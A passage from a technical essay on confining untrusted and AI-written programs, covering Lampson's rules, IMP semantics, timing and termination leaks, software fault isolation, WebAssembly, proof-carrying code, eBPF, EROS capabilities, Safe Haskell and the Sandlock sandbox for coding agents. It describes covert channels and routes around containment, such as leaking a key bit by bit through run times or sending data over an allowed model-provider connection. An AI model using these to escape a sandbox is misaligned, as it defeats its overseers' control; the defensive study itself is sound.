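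A supervisor can avoid Schneider's limit if it controls more than one run. In the tax case, it could start two isolated copies of the service. It gives the first a made-up income, sends the resulting bill, and discards the tax figure. It gives the second the real income, sends the resulting tax figure to the customer, and discards the bill. Whatever the service computes, the bill that is sent cannot depend on the real income, because the first copy never received it. An honest service with a fixed price still sends the right bill, but one that charges by income will send the wrong amount. If the supervisor sends the bill before it starts the second copy, the bill's timing is also independent of the real income. Other programs on the machine may still be able to measure the load the second copy creates while it works on the real income.

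## Languages so small that the rules hold by construction

Harrison and colleagues made their question about access rights decidable by restricting what a command may do. A language designer can treat confinement the same way and leave out every construct that reaches beyond the program's own variables. IMP is the standard small example, and researchers have built a prototype for confining AI-written programs on it. Harvard's *IMP* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the whole grammar in a few lines:

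```
a ::= x | n | a + a | a × a
b ::= true | false | a < a
c ::= skip | x := a | c ; c | if b then c else c | while b do c
```

Here a stands for an arithmetic expression, b for a test and c for a command, while x is any variable and n any whole number. The semicolon runs one command after another. A simple tax service fits easily:

```
tax := 0;
if 10000 < income then tax := (income + (−10000)) × 20 else skip
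```

The program charges 20 per cent on income above $10,000. IMP has no division, so the program takes the income in dollars and gives the tax in cents. An income of 30,000 gives 400,000 cents, or $4,000. Software Foundations' *Imp*, a textbook chapter, includes a factorial loop that is hardly longer than this program. *The IMP Language*, a set of course notes, describes IMP as Turing complete, which means that with integers of any size it can compute whatever any other programming language can. The grammar limits what a program can access without limiting what it can calculate.

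### What an IMP program means

A state assigns a number to every variable. The meaning of a command is the set of all pairs (s, t) such that the command, started in state s, finishes in state t. Isabelle's *Theory Big_Step*, a file of definitions and proofs for that proof assistant, fixes these pairs with seven rules:

- "skip" pairs every state with itself.
- "x := a" pairs s with the state that differs from s only in that x now holds the value of a.
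- "c₁ ; c₂" pairs s with t if c₁ takes s to some middle state and c₂ takes that state to t.
- "if" has two rules, one for each outcome of the test, and each runs one branch.
- "while" also has two rules. If the test is false, the loop ends and the state stays as it was. If the test is true, the body runs once and the whole loop starts again from the result.

Some starting states lead to no final state. For example, the command "while 0 < x do skip" runs forever from x = 1, so its meaning contains no pair that starts with that state. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh state that an expression has exactly one value in each state, and a command has at most one final state. A command is therefore a partial function from states to states, where "partial" means that it may give no result for some states.

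The proof that there is at most one final state is by induction over commands. One checks the claim for "skip" and assignment, then shows that it holds for each larger command if it holds for the parts. In a sequence, the first command leads to at most one middle state, and the second leads from there to at most one final state. In an "if", the test has one value, so only one branch runs.

Loops are harder to define because the rule for a loop mentions the loop itself. In *Theory Denotational*, Loetzbeyer, Sandner and Nipkow therefore build the meaning of a loop in stages. Stage 0 is empty. Stage n + 1 contains (s, s) for every state s in which the test is false. If the test is true in s, it contains (s, t) whenever the body takes s to some state that stage n pairs with t. Stage n holds the runs that evaluate the test at most n times, and the loop's meaning is the union of all the stages.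 If the body is a function, so is each stage. The union is then a function too, because each stage contains the one before it, and if two stages paired a state with different final states, the later stage would contain both pairs and would not be a function.

The same induction shows that a command changes only the variables it assigns to, and that the final values depend only on the starting values. None of the seven rules involves a file, a clock, another program or an earlier run. For confinement, this absence matters more than the uniqueness of the result. Uniqueness also helps, because an implementation can't leak a secret through its choice of output when only one output is allowed.

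### Lampson's rules, one by one

Suppose a supervisor builds the starting state from the customer's input, runs the program, and gives the final state only to the customer. Lampson's rules then apply as follows.

| Rule | Does IMP satisfy it? | What the supervisor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Yes. The result depends only on the starting state. | A fresh starting state for every call |
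| Total isolation | Yes, as far as the program's own commands go. The grammar has no call. | Control over the work that the interpreter causes, such as fetching memory |
| Transitivity | It has nothing to apply to, since the program calls no other. | Its own trustworthiness |
| Masking | That depends on who can observe running time, memory use and termination. | Limits that the caller sets without reference to the secret |
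| Enforcement | Not by itself. IMP's meaning does not include time or memory use. | Padding and a cut-off |

The first row depends on the supervisor. Lampson's test for ALGOL procedures ruled out global variables, but IMP variables are all global, and their values remain in the final state after the run. If the supervisor reused one customer's final state as the next caller's starting state, the income figure would still be in its variable when the service's owner called, which is Lampson's leak 0.

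Total isolation has a similar qualification, because Lampson counted every transfer of control that a program causes. An IMP program cannot make requests, but the interpreter that carries out its commands needs memory and processor time. The command "x := x × x" roughly doubles the length of a large number. Starting from 2, thirty squarings give a number about a billion bits long, which fills 134 megabytes, and forty would need 137 gigabytes. A program with a single variable can therefore put a heavy or light load on the machine, depending on the secret. This is leak 6 again, which falls under masking and enforcement.

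The work required for masking and enforcement depends on who can observe the program. If customers run it on their own disconnected computers and nobody else can watch, the two rules require no work. If an outsider can see when the answer arrives, the supervisor has to control the running time. If the outsider also runs programs on the same machine, the supervisor has to control the load too.

Lampson's masking rule also leaves the decision about the bill to the customer. But if the program computes a variable called "bill" and the supervisor copies it to the owner, the program has a legitimate channel to the owner. The customer then needs something like the type check of Volpano and colleagues to keep the income out of the bill.

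### A loop that leaks through its running time

Let the variable secret hold a number from 0 to 255, and take this program:

```
while 0 < secret do secret := secret + (−1)
```

Every run ends with secret equal to 0, so the final state reveals nothing about the starting value. The program satisfies noninterference and passes the type check, because the body of the loop assigns only to a secret variable. But a run that starts with secret equal to k evaluates the loop test k + 1 times. In the construction by stages, the pair for k first appears at stage k + 1, and taking the union of the stages discards that number. Anyone who can time the run accurately can recover the stage number, and therefore k.

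*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith) provides a framework for measuring the leak. A deterministic program sorts the possible secrets into groups, and the observer cannot distinguish secrets within the same group. With m groups, the observer learns at most log₂ m bits. The counting loop has 256 different running times, so an observer who can tell them all apart learns log₂ 256 = 8 bits, which is the whole secret. A coarser clock that only separates blocks of 16 neighbouring values gives 16 groups, so the observer learns at most 4 bits.

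A program that leaks few bits can still pose a large risk, because the usual measure is an average. Smith compares two programs, applied here to a secret of 16 random bits. The first reveals the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. The second always reveals the last three bits. The first leaks less on average, about 2.2 bits compared with 3, but it lets an observer learn the whole secret in one run out of eight, whereas an observer of the second has a 1 in 8,192 chance of guessing it. Smith therefore proposes measuring the chance that the observer's best single guess is right. The same caution applies to information leaked through running times.

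The supervisor can close the channel by padding, which means holding back every answer until the longest possible run would have finished. All 256 secrets then fall into one group, so the leak is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. On a shared machine, the supervisor must also keep up the load after the real work stops, as Lampson's enforcement rule requires. If every value of the secret is equally likely, an unpadded run evaluates the test 128.5 times on average, so padding to 256 roughly doubles the average running time. Padding slows some other programs far more, since one that usually needs a second but occasionally needs an hour will always take an hour.

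Customers who can tolerate a small leak have a faster option. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) presents a language whose type system bounds how much a program can leak through timing, under stated assumptions about the hardware. Its method includes predictive mitigation, which releases results on a schedule. For the counting loop, a simple schedule would release the answer only at the times needed for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 tests. With nine possible release times, the timing would leak at most 3.2 bits, and every answer would arrive in less than twice the time it needs.

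Full padding also requires a worst-case running time, which an arbitrary IMP program may not have. Because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will halt, the supervisor has to choose a time limit beforehand and cut off any run that reaches it. It holds any earlier answer until the limit. Outsiders learn at most one bit if they can see whether the supervisor cut the program off, and nothing if the supervisor tells only the customer.

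Leaking one bit per run may still be too much if the service runs often. A malicious program can loop forever if a chosen bit of the secret is 1 and halt otherwise. It keeps no memory between runs, so it cannot count them, and its input must include something, such as a serial number, that determines which bit to leak. It can then leak a 256-bit key in 256 runs. A supervisor that cannot hide the cut-off should therefore limit the number of runs on the same secret.

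### Languages that always terminate and languages without side effects

A designer can remove endless loops by replacing "while b do c" with "loop x do c", which reads x once on entry and repeats the body that many times, even if the body changes x. Induction over commands then shows that every program finishes, so no program can signal anything by failing to finish.

Timing remains a problem, because "loop secret do skip" takes as long as the counting loop did. Nor does a guarantee of finishing mean finishing soon:

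```
y := 1;
loop n do y := y + y;
loop y do skip
```

With n = 100, the last line repeats about 10³⁰ times, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion repetitions a second. Every run is finite, but the supervisor still needs a cut-off, and if the cut-off is visible, the one-bit leak returns. If public values determine all the loop counts, one can often calculate the worst-case running time from the program's text and pad every run to that length.

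The guarantee limits what programs in this language can compute. Suppose its one-input programs are numbered p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1. A computer can calculate d, since every pₙ finishes, but no program in the language can, because d differs from each pₙ at the input n. Therefore, nobody can write an interpreter for the language in the language itself.

Leaks remain undecidable even if every program is guaranteed to terminate. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that simulates it for n steps, where n is a public input, and copies secret into leak if the machine has halted by then. The program always finishes, and it leaks for some n exactly when the machine halts, so an exact test for leaks would solve the halting problem.

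Proof assistants such as Lean require termination for a different reason. They treat a proof as a kind of program, and without this requirement a function that only calls itself could be declared to return anything, including a proof that 0 = 1.

In a pure functional language, a function has no side effects and always returns the same result for the same arguments. It cannot carry data from one call to the next or reach a file, so it is memoryless and totally isolated. Haskell is the best-known example. Unless the programmer uses one of the language's few escape hatches, a Haskell function from numbers to numbers is pure, and any program that reads a file or contacts the network has "IO" in its type. A supervisor can therefore reject any program that uses an escape hatch or has "IO" in its type. A pure Haskell function may still run forever.

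Haskell also shows that a language can be defined without memory but still use memory when it runs. Its implementation usually postpones a calculation until something needs the result, then stores the result for later use. If two functions share a postponed calculation, the second finishes sooner when the first has already triggered it. This doesn't change either function's result, but someone who times the second can learn whether the first triggered the calculation.

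Restricted languages of this kind are in everyday use. Starlark, formerly Skylark, is a dialect of Python made for Bazel, Google's tool for building software. According to Bazel's *Design of Skylark* (2017), the language forbids input and output and access to the date and time, and it fixes the order in which a program reads the entries of a dictionary (a table of keys and values). The Starlark specification also rules out random numbers. The designers wanted the same build file to give the same result every time, and the restrictions they chose for that purpose also confine programs considerably.

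Untrusted Starlark code is not entirely safe to run, because a hostile script can use up the machine's memory. The documentation of starlark-pyo3, a package for running Starlark from Python, therefore overstates the language's safety when it repeats the design principle that executing such code is safe. The Starlark specification also lets the application that runs a script add functions. Each added function enlarges the interface, and a single one that writes to a shared file can break the isolation. In WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, the host also decides which outside functions a program receives.

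### Adding features back

Most useful programs need something that IMP lacks. Adding the missing features one at a time shows what each does to the rules.

A persistent variable keeps its value between calls, so the program is no longer memoryless and leak 0 returns. If each customer has a separate copy that nobody else's calls can reach, the variable is just another input from that customer, and the only damage is that one customer's calls can be linked together.

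Reading a clock requires a call to the supervisor, so a program that can read one is not totally isolated. The clock sends nothing out by itself, but it makes other channels easier to use. A memoryless program can use it to work out which bit of a key to send at a given moment, and to measure the load that others put on the machine. The final state then no longer depends only on the starting state. A counter of the program's own steps has none of these effects, because the starting state determines its value. Lipner's virtual time was meant to work the same way.

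File access also breaks total isolation, and it makes transitivity relevant because the program now relies on a file system that serves other people too. Read permission is enough for Lampson's leak 5, in which the service signals through a file's lock without changing the file. The supervisor can avoid this by copying the file's contents into the starting state before the run, so that the program gets the data without making a request.

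A network call breaks transitivity, and no supervisor, however trustworthy, can repair this, because the remote computer is outside its control. That computer is not confined, and the customer generally does not trust it. Even a request that only fetches a page reveals which page was requested and when.

Sending messages during a run also removes the one-bit limit on what termination can leak. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, gives a program that counts up from zero, sends each number over a public channel, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number to arrive is the secret. The usual type check accepts this program because the counting does not depend on the secret and the endless loop sends nothing. Three established checking tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, also accept it.

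Askarov and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast such leaks can be. If a program passes the check and the outsider watches a single run, the program cannot reliably reveal its secret in a time that grows only polynomially with the secret's length. A program that counts through a million numbers a second reaches a 32-bit secret within 72 minutes, but it could need 10²⁵ years to reach a 128-bit key. The limit therefore helps protect long random keys but does very little to protect an income figure.

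In IMP, "x := 1" and "x := 0; x := 1" are the same function, but a second thread that reads x between the two assignments can distinguish them. *Smallstep*, a textbook chapter, explains that the meaning of a concurrent program has to include its intermediate states because other code can observe them. If the second thread belongs to someone else, the shared variable is a storage channel and isolation has failed.

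If both threads belong to the confined program, they still cannot call other programs, but the result may depend on the order in which the supervisor runs them. The customer can then no longer predict from the starting state what the program will put into a channel, which makes masking much harder. The program can also make its own rough clock by having one thread increment a variable continuously while the other reads it.

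### What the mathematics leaves out

The theorems about IMP concern pairs of states, but a real run also involves an interpreter and a chip. The interpreter has to store numbers of any size, for example, so it needs routines that allocate memory. A mistake in one of them could let a program read or overwrite memory outside its own variables. The theorems would still be true, but the customer would no longer be protected. An IMP state also leaves out the processor's caches, which affect how long a run takes and keep traces of it afterwards.

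Confinement also does not make the answer correct. The program "tax := 0" is confined, but it gives most customers the wrong figure. The answer can still do harm after it leaves the sandbox, because a number can encode any text, including another program. If the customer runs that program, it acts with all the customer's permissions.

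## Confining ordinary code

Most useful software runs as machine code compiled from languages such as C, and machine code has none of IMP's limits. A single instruction can write to any address in the process's memory, jump to any other address or call the operating system. IMP's grammar ensures that a program can access only its own variables, and a supervisor has to impose an equivalent restriction on machine code before it can apply Lampson's rules.

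### Software fault isolation

Putting two programs in separate address spaces slows them down if they call each other constantly, because every call has to pass through the kernel. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way to run an untrusted module, such as a database extension, in the same address space as its host. The compiler adds instructions to the module's machine code so that the module cannot write or jump outside its assigned memory.

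The module has one region for code and one for data, and all the addresses in a region begin with the same bits. Suppose the data region runs from 0x10000000 to 0x1FFFFFFF. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.) Before every write whose target it cannot determine in advance, the compiler inserts two instructions:

1. AND the address with 0x0FFFFFFF, which sets the first digit to 0 and leaves the other seven alone.
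2. OR the result with 0x10000000, which sets the first digit to 1.

A write aimed at 0x7FFF1234, outside the region, is redirected to an address inside it: the first instruction changes the address to 0x0FFF1234, and the second changes that to 0x1FFF1234. An address already inside the region, such as 0x10000040, comes out unchanged, so a correct module works as before. Masking redirects a bad write without detecting it, so the module can damage only its own data. A slower variant uses four instructions to check the address and stop the module if it is outside the region, which helps programmers find the fault.

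A hostile module could jump straight to the write and skip the masking. The compiler therefore reserves a few processor registers for the inserted instructions, and every risky write takes its address from a reserved register. If the module jumps past the masking, that register still holds the last masked address, which is inside the region. When the host loads the module, a verifier checks that every instruction sequence that changes a reserved register leaves a valid address in it, and rejects the module if any does not. The host has to trust this verifier, but not the compiler.

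The original technique worked only on processors with simple, uniform instructions. Instructions on ordinary PC processors vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can run a different instruction that the verifier never examined. McCamant and Morrisett solved this in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006) by dividing the code into fixed blocks and forcing jumps to land at the start of a block.

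On the two machines that Wahbe and colleagues tested, masking writes and jumps added 4.3 per cent to the running time on average. On one of them, a call into the module and back took as little as 1.1 microseconds, compared with about 205 microseconds for sending a byte to a separate address space and back. But these tests left reads unmasked, so the module could read anything in its host's memory. Masking reads as well raised the average overhead to 21.8 per cent on one machine and 17.6 per cent on the other.

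Confinement needs the slower version, which also masks reads. If reads are unmasked, a module can obtain secrets that nobody gave it. A second module in the same address space can also read whatever the first writes in its own region, so the first can use that region as a storage channel without making a call.

When the compiler masks reads as well, the module can leave its region only through a jump table, a read-only list of entry points that the host supplies. If the table only lets the module return its answer, the module is close to total isolation. If the module needs the operating system, the compiler replaces each system call with a call to trusted code that decides whether to allow it, so transitivity depends on that code. The data region keeps its contents between calls, so the host has to clear it to make the module memoryless. The rules of masking and enforcement, which deal with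 running time and load, are still not met, although the host can use a timer to stop a module that runs too long.

### WebAssembly

The major browser makers introduced WebAssembly in 2017 so that web pages could run code compiled from languages such as C at nearly full speed. Servers and plug-in systems now use it too. Software fault isolation adds limits to machine code, whereas WebAssembly's instructions cannot express an address outside the module.

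A module keeps its data in a linear memory, an array of bytes with addresses starting at 0. The runtime stops the module if a read or write extends past the end of the array. For example, in a memory of 65,536 bytes, a four-byte read at address 65,534 would run two bytes over. Many runtimes avoid checking each access in software. In the usual 32-bit format, an address is the sum of two 32-bit numbers, so it is always below 8 gibibytes. The runtime reserves that much address space and makes everything beyond the array inaccessible, so the hardware catches any access past the end.

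WebAssembly also has structured control flow, so no instruction can jump to an arbitrary address. A branch can go only to the start of a loop or the end of a block that contains it, and a call identifies a function by number. If the program computes that number at run time, the runtime checks that the function exists and has the expected type. Return addresses are outside linear memory, so a module that overruns a buffer can corrupt its own data but cannot change where a function returns. Before the module starts, the runtime checks in one pass that every instruction receives operands of the right type and every branch has a valid target.

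A WebAssembly module must list everything it needs from outside as imports, and the host decides what to supply for each. A module without imports can only compute. The tax service, compiled without imports as one function that takes an income and returns a tax figure, satisfies total isolation to the same extent as an IMP program. Each import reopens a path, as each feature added to IMP did. For example, an import that writes to a log restores Lampson's leak 1 if the owner can read the log. Linear memory and global variables keep their values between calls, so to make the module memoryless, the host must use a fresh copy for each call.

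Even without imports, a module can get a little information about the machine. It can try to grow its linear memory, and the WebAssembly specification allows this to fail when the host has none to spare. Another program could then signal to the module by using up memory. The host can prevent this by setting a maximum and reserving that much memory in advance. Some runtimes can stop a module after a fixed number of instructions, but the same number of instructions may take different amounts of time. The host therefore remains responsible for masking and enforcement. It must also trust the runtime's compiler, though researchers have verified parts of the compiler in some systems.

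### Proof-carrying code

Masking and bounds checks slow a program down because they happen while it runs. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) moves all the checking to before the program starts. The host publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The host checks the proof once and can then run the code any number of times without further checks.

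The policy has two parts. The safety rules state which operations the code may perform and under what conditions. The interface states what the code may assume when the host calls it and what must hold when it returns. A fixed algorithm turns the code into a verification condition, a logical formula that guarantees compliance if someone can prove it. The algorithm works backwards through the program. For a read, it adds the requirement that the address is readable. For an assignment, it replaces the variable with the assigned expression in everything required so far. Take this fragment:

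```
r1 := r0 + 8
r2 := contents of address r1
return
```

The read requires r1 to hold a readable address. The first line sets r1 to r0 + 8, so the supplier must prove that r0 + 8 is readable. If the interface guarantees that r0 points to two readable eight-byte words, the proof is immediate, because the second word starts at r0 + 8. If the first line added 16 instead, readability would not follow from that guarantee, and the supplier could not produce a valid proof.

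For loops, the supplier must also provide an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches a certain point. In Necula's example, a routine that adds up the numbers in a list, the invariant is that one register points to a list of the expected type and another holds an integer.

The host computes the verification condition itself from the code it received, so a proof about some other program is of no use. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it succeeds, the altered code is still safe. The host therefore doesn't need a digital signature or have to trust the supplier.

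Whether an arbitrary program obeys a safety policy is undecidable, but checking a given proof is simple and mechanical. Proof-carrying code therefore requires the supplier, who is in the best position to know why the program is safe, to provide a proof for the host to check. The host rejects a program that has no proof, even if it is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this method to network packet filters, which decide which incoming data to pass on. The kernel checked each proof in one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than equivalents made with software fault isolation. However, packet filters are short, and Necula and Lee named finding the proofs as the main practical difficulty.

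The policy determines which of Lampson's rules the method secures. A policy that permits no outside calls gives total isolation, and a policy could also require the code to pass an information-flow check like that of Volpano and colleagues. Necula's policy for the list routine covered only memory and data types. His theorem guarantees that code with a valid proof reads only permitted memory and, if it finishes, returns a result of the right form. It does not guarantee that the code will finish, and his processor model has no clock, so the theorem does not show that masking and enforcement hold.

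### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets administrators load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the kernel to filter network traffic or record what the system is doing. A mistake in the kernel can crash the machine or expose all its data, so the kernel runs a verifier on each program before loading it and rejects any that the verifier cannot show to be safe. The programs come without a proof of safety, so the verifier has to work one out from the code.

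It does this by following the possible paths through the program and recording what each register may contain at each step, which is either a number within some range or a pointer to a memory area of known size. Suppose a program uses a byte from a network packet to pick an entry in a table of 64 bytes:

```
i := first byte of the packet
if i > 63 then exit
x := table[i]
```

After the first line, the verifier records that i is between 0 and 255. On the path that continues past the second line, it narrows the range to between 0 and 63. The table's entries are numbered 0 to 63, so the read is safe. Without the second line, the verifier would reject the program.

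Like the type check for information flow, the verifier rejects some safe programs. If the second line read "if i × i > 3969 then exit", i would still be at most 63 afterward, since 63² is 3969. But the verifier would narrow only the range of the product and leave i between 0 and 255, so it would reject the program.

The verifier rejects a program if checking it would mean examining more than a million instructions, counted over all the paths it follows. This limit keeps the verifier's own work finite. It accepts an ordinary loop only if it can follow the loop to its end within the limit. This makes eBPF similar to the small languages in which every program terminates, which matters because a kernel must not run a program that never returns.

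A proof checker can be short, but the eBPF verifier is a large program that has to find its own argument that each program is safe, and all of it is part of the trusted computing base. An error in how it calculates the range of values a register can hold can make it accept an unsafe program, and researchers have found such errors.

The verifier protects the kernel from damage but does little to confine programs in Lampson's sense. An eBPF program can store data in tables that persist between runs and that ordinary processes can read, so it is not memoryless. It can also call a fixed set of kernel functions, one of which reads the clock, so it is not totally isolated. Users need both the tables and the function calls, because many eBPF programs exist to report what happens inside the kernel. Transitivity holds only if the kernel functions a program calls are trustworthy, and nothing controls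 what the program's timing reveals.

### Capabilities and EROS

These methods all confine a program to its own memory and give it a list of permitted outside calls. A capability system uses such lists for every program. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object, such as a file, and gives permission to use it. A program can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses two Unix commands to show the difference between giving a program a file's name and giving it the open file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, and the program has to open the files itself. It needs permission to open any file the user might name, so it runs with all the user's permissions. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open files to the program. The program needs no other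 access, but on Unix it still has the rest of the user's permissions. A capability system removes them.

A program can have a capability only if it started with it, created the object the capability refers to, or received the capability from another program that already had it and could send messages to the first. Two groups of programs with no references between them can therefore never become connected. Miller and Shapiro apply this to Lampson's problem by comparing the program to a pocket calculator. A buyer may not trust the calculator's arithmetic, but can see that no wires come out of the case. If a program's manufacturer supplies only the code and the customer supplies all the capabilities, the program has no connection that the customer did not give it.

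EROS, a research operating system, put this into practice with a trusted program called a constructor. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, a message to a mailing list, described how it works:

1. The developer asks the system for an empty constructor and puts in the program's code and every capability that a new copy should start with.
2. The developer seals the constructor, and nobody can add anything more.
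3. Before running the program, the customer asks the constructor whether a new copy would have any access to the outside world except what the customer supplies.
4. If the answer is no, the customer provides memory and processor time, and the constructor creates the copy.

The constructor is part of the operating system, so the developer cannot falsify its answer about whether the program is confined, and the customer can ask the system whether a given constructor is genuine. The constructor determines the answer in advance by testing each capability as the developer adds it. In a second message, Shapiro listed three kinds of capability that pass: those that belong to a small set of kernel services that are safe by definition, those that are read-only and "weak" (a restriction peculiar to this design), and those that lead to another sealed constructor whose own products pass the same tests.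 The third kind follows Lampson's transitivity rule almost exactly. If any capability fails, the constructor reports that the program is not confined.

The restriction to weak capabilities prevents a program from using read-only access to obtain write access. With an ordinary read-only capability to a storage object, a program could fetch a second capability stored there and, if that one allowed writing, use it to write to something outside. When a program fetches a capability through a weak one, the kernel makes the fetched capability weak and read-only too, or void if it was for sending messages to a process. Everything the program can reach through a weak capability is therefore read-only, however many steps it takes.

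*Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (Shapiro and Weber, 2000) proves that these checks are sufficient. It describes a broad class of capability systems mathematically, states what confinement requires, and shows that every system in the class confines a new program that passes a few checks before it starts. The proof has the same structure as an induction over IMP commands. At the start, the program can change only what the customer has authorised, and no operation in the model can extend that set without the customer's help.

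The proof applies to the design of EROS. In slides for a talk, Shapiro (2004) noted that the implementation had not been verified and would not be. For a later system, seL4, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of a related property in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, and that proof extends to the kernel's code. Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999), in *EROS*, found that the basic operations of EROS generally took about as long as similar operations in Linux.

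Several earlier papers had claimed that capability systems cannot enforce confinement or the \*-property, because a program that can send a message can include a capability in it. Miller and Shapiro replied that the customer can put a small trusted program between the two sides. Their program accepts whole numbers from the less secret side and lets the more secret side read the latest one. It passes on no capabilities and sends nothing back to the less secret side.

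All of this concerns overt communication, which uses channels the system provides on purpose. EROS does not enforce total isolation, since a confined program may call whatever it holds a capability for. It comes close to memorylessness, because each new copy starts from the same sealed contents and can store data only where the customer allows. The design does not address masking or enforcement. Shapiro accepted that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely, but argued that one can still confine authority, the power to act on things. A program cannot leak a capability it does not hold, and unless capabilities are just secret numbers, a receiver cannot build one from leaked bits. So a hostile plug-in may signal what it has read, but it cannot use a covert channel to gain control over anyone's files.

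### Safe Haskell

Safe Haskell is an extension that closes the loopholes in Haskell's type system. *Safe Haskell*, a set of slides by Terei, Mazières and colleagues (2011), motivates the extension with the example of a website that runs plug-ins uploaded by strangers. The site could require every plug-in to be a pure function. But Haskell's unsafePerformIO function performs input or output inside a calculation whose type looks pure, so a plug-in that uses it can read files despite its pure type.

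In the safe version of the language, the compiler refuses to import any module that provides such loopholes, so the host can rely on the types. All the checking happens when the host compiles the program. Terei and colleagues write in *Safe Haskell* (2012) that this restriction makes it possible to confine untrusted and even malicious code. According to the *Safe Haskell* chapter of GHC's manual, however, the extension provides only strict type safety, and developers have to build the sandbox on top of it.

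An older edition of the GHC manual shows how to confine a plug-in that needs to use some files. The developer defines a new type of action, RIO, with only two operations, reading a file and writing a file. Each operation first checks whether the path is on an approved list. The plug-in must have the type RIO, so it cannot perform any other input or output. The module that defines RIO uses ordinary input and output internally, and the developer has to mark it as trustworthy. A mistake in its path check could give the plug-in access to files that are not on the list.

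For pure functions, Safe Haskell ensures memorylessness and total isolation, but only for their results. With RIO, the two file operations become the interface, and transitivity depends on the file system and on who else can read the approved files. Types do not record how long a calculation takes or how much memory it uses, so the host must enforce the remaining two rules. The host must also trust the GHC compiler, its supporting tools and every module not compiled in safe mode. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides on containing advanced AI, lists ways around any confinement that relies on the language. The program may exploit a memory error in itself or in a library, exploit a hardware fault, or call a function that nobody recognised as able to run other code.

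### Operating-system sandboxes for AI-written code

AI coding agents write shell commands and scripts, install packages and run test suites, often dozens of times a minute. They use many languages and rely on existing tools, so a host can rarely require WebAssembly or Safe Haskell and has to confine unmodified programs instead. The natural place to do this is the system call, since a program needs one to open a file or connect to another computer.

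*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of this kind for Linux that needs no administrator rights or virtual machine. The sandbox relies on two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, which check each request as the program makes it. Landlock restricts the files that a program can read or write, the network ports it can connect to and the other processes it can contact. Seccomp filters system calls by type. Its original version allowed a program only the system calls for exiting and for using files it had already opened, but the current version lets the host choose which calls to allow.

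These rules cover decisions that the host can make in advance. Other decisions depend on values that appear only during the run, such as the address the program tries to reach. For these, the kernel pauses the program and passes the request to Sandlock's supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. If the supervisor only checked the address and let the program's call continue, a second thread in the program could replace the address before the kernel used it. The supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it cannot rule out such a race, it refuses the request.

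Sandlock can also redirect a program's file changes to a separate area and let the host decide afterwards whether to keep them. Discarding them makes the program memoryless as far as files are concerned. For larger tasks, the host can split the work into stages with different permissions, connected by pipes. For example, a stage that reads private data might have no network access, while the next can access only the network and the data that arrives through the pipe.

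Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on one laptop-class machine:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker (containers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Short network exchange, when the supervisor checks each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs (no such check) |

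If an agent ran sixty trivial commands a minute, they would take about a third of a second in total in Sandlock and about sixteen seconds in Docker. The extra 35 microseconds per network exchange hardly matter when a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

There is less evidence about Sandlock's security. It passed ten checks in which programs tried to break its rules, for example by reading a forbidden file, reaching an unlisted host or starting too many processes. These checks confirm that the rules work in the expected cases, but they did not include a serious attempt to escape. The two researchers describe their evaluation as preliminary, and one of them works for the company that develops Sandlock.

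A strict policy closes Lampson's leaks 1 to 3, because the program cannot write a file that its owner can read or send its owner a message. It does not necessarily close leak 5, because Linux lets a program lock a file with read-only access. Transitivity is harder to enforce because an agent usually needs the network. If the policy allows connections to a model provider, a hostile program can use the same connection to send data to the attacker's account with that provider. Sandlock can restrict requests to particular web addresses, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the program accepts a certificate that lets the sandbox read the traffic. A pipe between stages can carry any data, so a private file can still reach the network if the first stage passes it on.

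Sandlock's design does not include masking or enforcement. Wang and Zheng did not design it to protect against side channels, kernel flaws or deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources. Every program in the sandbox uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine. For users who may attack one another, Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead.

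## Prototypes that release an AI's output only with a proof

The main practical difficulty with Necula's proof-carrying code was finding the proofs. Language models can now write both programs and proofs, so researchers have built small prototypes in which an AI must prove a property of its code before anyone uses it, or in which a proof about the surrounding software covers every request the AI could make.

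### Hoare triples

A proof needs an exact statement of what the program should achieve. The standard form, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, is the Hoare triple {P} c {Q}. Here c is a program, the precondition P is a condition on the starting state, and the postcondition Q is a condition on the final state. The triple holds if every run of c that starts in a state satisfying P, and finishes, ends in a state satisfying Q. The IMP tax program gives a small example:

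```
{ 0 ≤ income }
tax := 0;
if 10000 < income then tax := (income + (−10000)) × 20 else skip
{ 0 ≤ tax and tax ≤ 20 × income }
```

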